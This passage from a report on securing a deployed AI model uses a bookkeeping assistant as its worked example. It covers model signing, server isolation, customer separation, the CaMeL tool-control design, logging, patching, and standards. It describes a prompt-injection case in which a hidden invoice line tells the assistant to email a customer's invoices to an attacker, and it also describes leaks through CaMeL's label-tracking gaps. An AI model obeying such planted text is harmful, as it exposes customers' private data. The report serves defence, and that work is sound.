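The left side is the money saved by stopping attacks, and the right side is the cost of the additional errors on normal inputs. For a model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

| Share of inputs from attackers | Attack costs the same as a normal error | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
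|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 0.94 points |

These figures leave out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust model. They conclude that most companies should leave the model as it is and protect the system around it. For example, a company can use digital signatures to detect tampering with its training data. But the table also shows that the answer depends heavily on the frequency and cost of attacks, which few companies can estimate well.

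The lack of recorded attacks on models is also uncertain evidence. Companies that do not monitor their models, like those where Mink and colleagues' interviewees worked, would miss many attacks. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) offers another explanation, that outsiders had little access to most companies' models, so practitioners may have been right not to worry. That explanation is weaker now that companies offer chatbots to the public and let agents read emails and web pages from strangers.

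In the collection by Ma and colleagues, 41 of the vulnerabilities require a language model, and 21 of those have the highest severity rating. In 20 of the 41, the program executed code or an expression that the model had written. For example, an attacker could lead a model used with Langroid, a library for building agents, to write a harmful expression that the program then ran.

Developers can reduce that danger without making the model resistant to manipulation. They can stop the program from executing the model's output, or run it in an isolated environment with few permissions. Ordinary repairs are a sensible first step for most teams because they also limit what an attacker gains by deceiving a model. They do not help when the model's answer is itself the security decision, as in a fraud detector, a malware scanner or a machine that reads ballots. Teams building these systems have to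 test the model against determined attackers from the start, even if nobody has recorded an attack on it.

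## What a secure deployment requires

Suppose a company sells bookkeeping software and adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their invoices. The company downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and runs it on its own inference server. A document store holds each customer's invoices. The model has tools for searching the store and sending email. Customers use the assistant through a gateway that checks their login and forwards their requests.

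This system has five trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub to company | Model files and their configuration | Someone has altered the files, or loading them runs a stranger's code |
| Customer to gateway | Requests | An outsider gets in, or a customer uses an administrator's function |
| Customer to customer, on the shared server | Cached computations and replies | One customer learns about another's invoices |
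| Document to model | Text that suppliers wrote | An invoice contains hidden instructions |
| Model to tools | Search terms, addresses and attachments | The assistant emails private data to an attacker |

The fourth boundary is easy to overlook because the invoices are in the company's own store, even though their text comes from suppliers the company has never dealt with.

### Obtaining and verifying the model

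The company first has to make sure that its files are the ones the developer published. Encrypting the download protects them only in transit, so it doesn't help if someone changed them on the hub beforehand or on the company's disk afterwards.

A digital signature covers the whole route. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a tool that signs models of any format and size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the method, which works in four steps:

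1. The developer's program computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's repository.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash.
3. The developer signs the manifest, either with an ordinary private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login such as an email address.
4. The company's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

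The company also has to specify whose signature it expects. Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown person proves nothing useful. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the signer's claimed identity and login provider as inputs. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, gives users the exact address to check for. It also tells them to check that they haven't added, removed or changed any files since the download.

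A valid signature proves that the holder of that identity signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe. The signature will be valid even if the model contains a hidden backdoor or was trained on poisoned data without the developer's knowledge. A thief who takes over the developer's account can also produce valid signatures.

Provenance is the wider record of a model's origin, including its training data, the model it was adapted from and every later conversion. Signatures currently cover little of this. OpenSSF lists training-data sources, model version and hardware as possible additions to its signature format. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that signing stored files does not cover the model's answers. A customer therefore cannot tell from the signature which model produced a reply. Even a complete signed record would only show the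 company who made each statement about the model, and the company would still have to decide whether to believe it.

If the company compresses the model into a lower-precision number format, the files change and the developer's signature no longer matches. The company therefore has to verify the original's signature first, then convert the model on a machine it controls and sign the result itself.

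To test the control, an engineer changes one byte in a copy of the model and confirms that the server refuses to load it, then repeats the test with a copy signed under the wrong identity. The check takes little time, since a program that reads one gigabyte per second needs 140 seconds to hash a 140-gigabyte model. If the developer publishes no signature, the company can record the hashes at the first download, which will expose later changes but not earlier ones.

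A signature does not verify a model's behaviour, so the company also has to test the model. EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Testing takes far more work than checking a signature, and it can still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### Loading the model and isolating the server

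A verified file can still run code when a program loads it. The company therefore chooses safetensors files over pickle, refuses to run code from the model's repository, and loads the model in a process that cannot connect to the internet. Blocking the connection would also have stopped an attack through the configuration flaw in Transformers, which had to download its code from a second repository. An engineer can test the block by trying to open an outside connection from that process. Some unusual models need their own code, and someone has to read that code before the company can use them.

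The inference server runs on a private network where only the gateway can connect to it. It holds no passwords for the document store or the email system, and it can't start connections to the internet. An attacker who takes over the server through an unknown flaw can read the requests passing through it but can't copy the whole document store. Operators running Ray lacked this protection when strangers submitted jobs to their clusters.

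Checking isolation takes two tests. An engineer first scans the company's addresses from outside the network and confirms that only the gateway answers. The engineer then tries to reach the document store, the email system and an outside website from inside the inference server, and all three attempts should fail. The company should repeat both tests after every change to the network, because a single setting can open the server to everyone. Isolation also makes maintenance harder, since engineers have to bring in updates by a separate route and diagnose faults on a machine they cannot reach directly.

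### Keeping customers apart

The gateway identifies the customer from the login and attaches that identity to the request. The search tool must use this identity, never one supplied by the model. If the model could fill in the customer's name, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it search someone else's documents. The tool also checks that each document it returns belongs to that customer. OpenAI added a similar check to its servers after the ChatGPT cache bug.

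The gateway lets a role use functions such as changing settings or creating keys only if a rule explicitly allows it. The inference server uses a separate salt for each customer to keep customers' cache entries apart.

An engineer can check most of these requirements with two restricted test accounts. The engineer stores a unique phrase in one account and tries to retrieve it from the other, both through the assistant and by calling each function directly. Neither account should be able to use any administrator function. These tests cannot find timing leaks, so the engineer also has to compare response times, as in the audit of providers described earlier. The main drawback of meeting these requirements is the extra computation that separate caches need.

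### Limiting the tools

Letting the assistant both read suppliers' text and send email is dangerous. An invoice might contain a line in white type telling the assistant to send all of the customer's invoices to an outside address. No available training or filter reliably prevents a model from following such a line. It is safer to assume that the model will sometimes follow it, and to have the surrounding code block the resulting email.

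Least privilege is the simplest form of this. The search tool can read but not change documents, and the email tool can write only to addresses the customer has approved. Isolating the tools in a sandbox does not achieve the same thing. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email at all, an attacker can still use an injected prompt to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A fixed list of recipients prevents that, but it also stops customers from emailing anyone new.

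CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 with Google DeepMind, allows finer rules. It treats the model as untrusted and puts the protection in ordinary code. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose a customer writes, "Send my latest invoice from Hill Ltd to my accountant."

1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request but none of the documents. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: find the latest invoice from Hill Ltd, look up the accountant's address, send the email.
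2. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan line by line, calls the search tool. It labels the invoice with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. If a step requires understanding the invoice, such as finding its number, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value, which the interpreter labels as coming from the invoice.
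4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that looks at the call and its labels and then allows or denies it.

Let $r$ be the recipient's address, $a$ the attachment and $T$ the set of sources the company trusts for addresses, such as the customer's own request and address book. The policy for email could be

$$\text{allow the email} \iff \text{sources}(r)\subseteq T \;\text{ and }\; r\in\text{readers}(a).$$

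The hidden line in the invoice never reaches the privileged model, so it cannot add a step to the plan. It may cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, but that address carries the invoice's label, so the policy rejects it. The company does not have to recognise the attack, because the decision depends on where the address came from, not on how the hidden line is worded.

The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false invoice number or a misleading summary, which the interpreter will label correctly and pass on. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the sequence of actions only if the quarantined model controls no part of that sequence. The separation does not by itself protect the data used in those actions, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies.

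Researchers test such defences on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which agents come across injected instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks there and completed about as many tasks as before. But Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's success at the benchmark's banking tasks. Those tasks resemble the bookkeeping assistant's work, so the company would have to measure how many legitimate requests its own policies block.

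### The code behind CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL's security depends on the interpreter, the policies and the list of trusted sources, rather than on whether the model resists an instruction. These three components can contain the same kinds of flaw as any other software. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in the code that tracks labels.

The first occurs when a plan skips a step. Suppose a plan may read a customer's bank balance but must not reveal it. The plan sets a variable to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the plan skips the change. CaMeL relabels a variable only when the plan changes it, so the "yes" still counts as public, although it reveals that the balance is high. A policy that relies on the label will let it through. Security researchers have known about this problem for decades.

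The second gap is outside the interpreter, where an ordinary Python loop restarts the plan after a failure. Nothing tracks the information that reaches this loop. A policy may block an attempt or allow it depending on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about that secret. Leaking one such fact is usually tolerable, but the loop allows repeated attempts, and an attacker who can vary them could recover the whole secret.

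Both are plausible results of adding information tracking to a general-purpose language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python is part of the problem, because features such as exceptions make it hard to analyse where information can go, and recommends a small language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built one and gave a computer-checked proof that secrets and untrusted data cannot influence results they should not. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. It does cover the interpreter that actually runs, which removes one common gap between a theorem and its code. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. They tested only the banking tasks, and the proof does not show that a company's policies are right.

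A system with several agents must also keep the labels on data that passes between them. If one agent copies text from an invoice into its written instructions to a second agent, the text loses the label marking it as untrusted, and the second agent treats it as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes an interpreter that keeps instructions and data in separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL would not provide this protection.

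CaMeL's policies also apply to one call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as "every ticket that the assistant opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the plan before it runs. Their program turns the plan into a diagram of all the steps it could take, and a model checker searches the whole diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries again. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo. Because the program simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

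The bookkeeping company can test the code directly, without a model. An engineer writes plans by hand that try to pass a supplier's address to the email tool, including through skipped steps and repeated attempts, and confirms that the interpreter refuses every one. A company with only two tools may reasonably decide that a list of approved recipients and a confirmation from the customer are enough, since the code for both is short enough to read in full.

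### Logging and testing

After a control fails, the company can use logs to find out what happened. For each request, the company records the customer, the model's hash, the settings in force, every tool call with its arguments, and each refusal. Without the arguments, an investigator would know that the assistant had sent an email but not to whom. The logs belong on a separate machine that accepts new entries from other servers but does not let them delete old ones, so that an attacker who takes over the gateway cannot remove the evidence.

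An engineer can test the logs by making an unusual request and asking a colleague to reconstruct it from the logs alone. The main drawback of logging is that it creates another store of customers' private data, which needs its own access controls and a deletion date for each entry.

Security testing has to cover the assembled system, because many of the flaws described earlier appear only when components that work correctly on their own are combined. Testers adapt their prompt injections to the defences, check their attack code as described earlier, and confirm that the filter and the model process the same text. A company that later trains the model on customers' invoices with DP-SGD would also need a privacy audit and a separate review of its random number generator.

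ETSI recommends using independent testers with skills relevant to AI and repeating security tests after every major update. It also requires companies to review their threat model whenever they add or change a setting, which could catch configuration flaws. Testing is probably the most expensive of these controls, because it takes skilled people and the company has to keep paying for it.

### Patching and withdrawal

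To patch quickly, the company needs an inventory of the model, the inference server, the gateway and all their dependencies, and someone assigned to read the security notices for each. It also needs to keep the last working version to go back to if an update breaks something.

The attack times cited earlier from the 2026 review *SoK* suggest how little time remains. Suppose the company installs updates on one fixed day a month. A patch then waits about 15 days on average, which was usually fast enough in 2018 and 2019. But a monthly schedule installs only about one patch in six within 5 days, the average time to the first attack in 2023:

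$$\frac{5}{30}\approx 17\% .$$

If attacks now tend to begin before the patch exists, as the estimate for 2025 suggests, no patching schedule is fast enough. AI-assisted discovery is unlikely to explain most of the decline in the time available to patch, since much of that decline happened before 2023. But AI-assisted discovery may be adding to the growing number of published vulnerabilities, which would leave the company with more notices to read in less time.

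The company therefore needs a way to respond before a patch exists. It can switch off the affected function or disconnect the email tool while the rest of the assistant keeps working. Isolation also matters more, because it limits the damage from a flaw that nobody has published yet. To check how quickly it patches, the company measures the time from each patch's release until it has confirmed that every server runs the new version. Faster patching leaves less time to test updates and causes more interruptions, and a faulty update may remove a protection.

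When the company replaces the assistant, it cancels the old one's keys and tool permissions, removes its server from the network, and deletes the cached prompts, the copies of customers' documents and any model trained on them. Otherwise a forgotten server may stay online for years without patches. The engineer confirms that the old address no longer responds and that the old keys no longer work. Deletion also removes evidence, so the company has to finish any open investigation first and keep the logs it still needs.

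### What standards and laws require

In December 2026, most of the detailed guidance on AI security was voluntary, and most of the binding law was general or had not yet taken effect.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of models. It uses "shall" in many provisions, but defines this as a requirement of a voluntary code. The government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard, and ETSI's EN 304 223 repeats most of it almost word for word. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse the standard. That deadline does not bind companies, which have to follow the standard only if a contract or a law requires it.

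In the United States, NIST's SP 800-218A (July 2024) adds recommendations for generative AI to NIST's general guidance on secure software development. It is voluntary too, and deals mainly with how developers build models and software. NIST is also preparing overlays, which select and adapt controls from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, for particular kinds of AI system. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents. NIST's page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* announced the project's new name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At that point the page offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, so a company could not yet apply a finished overlay.

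The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They notify their national response team and ENISA at the same time through one platform, and the full Act applies from 11 December 2027 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). The deadlines are 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification (itcko-web.pages.dev, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), which a company without good logs would struggle to meet.

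The Act covers products with digital elements, such as software that customers install. If the bookkeeping company sells the assistant as part of such a program, the reporting duty probably applies. An assistant offered only as a website may fall outside the Act. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, also have to report to the extent that they are involved in development. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says that this duty starts later.

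Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It requires developers to address, where appropriate, threats including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. An assistant that finds invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that decides who gets a loan would be. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15 therefore did not yet bind either kind of assistant in December 2026.

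ETSI's standard is the most detailed of the finished documents for a company in this position, but it leaves several questions from the worked example unanswered.

| Step | What ETSI requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying the model | Developers publish hashes of model components | Whether anyone signs the hashes, without which an attacker who replaces a file can replace its hash too |
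| Loading the model | Secure supply-chain processes | Which file formats a company may load |
| Keeping customers apart | Suitable access controls for models and data | Shared caches and response times |
| Limiting the tools | Only the permissions that the system needs | Where the address in a permitted email came from |
| Testing | Security tests before deployment | Whether the attack code works, and whether the filter and the model read the same input |
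| Patching | Security updates where possible | How soon |

The other documents do not fill the gaps on caches, email addresses and faulty tests. Article 15 lists kinds of attack but no methods of defence, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins only after someone has exploited a flaw. NIST's overlays for agents may eventually deal with tool calls. ETSI's general requirement that systems withstand attacks and unexpected inputs could be read to cover all of these failures, but a company could follow every specific provision in the standard and still let the contents of a supplier's invoice determine where its customers' data goes.
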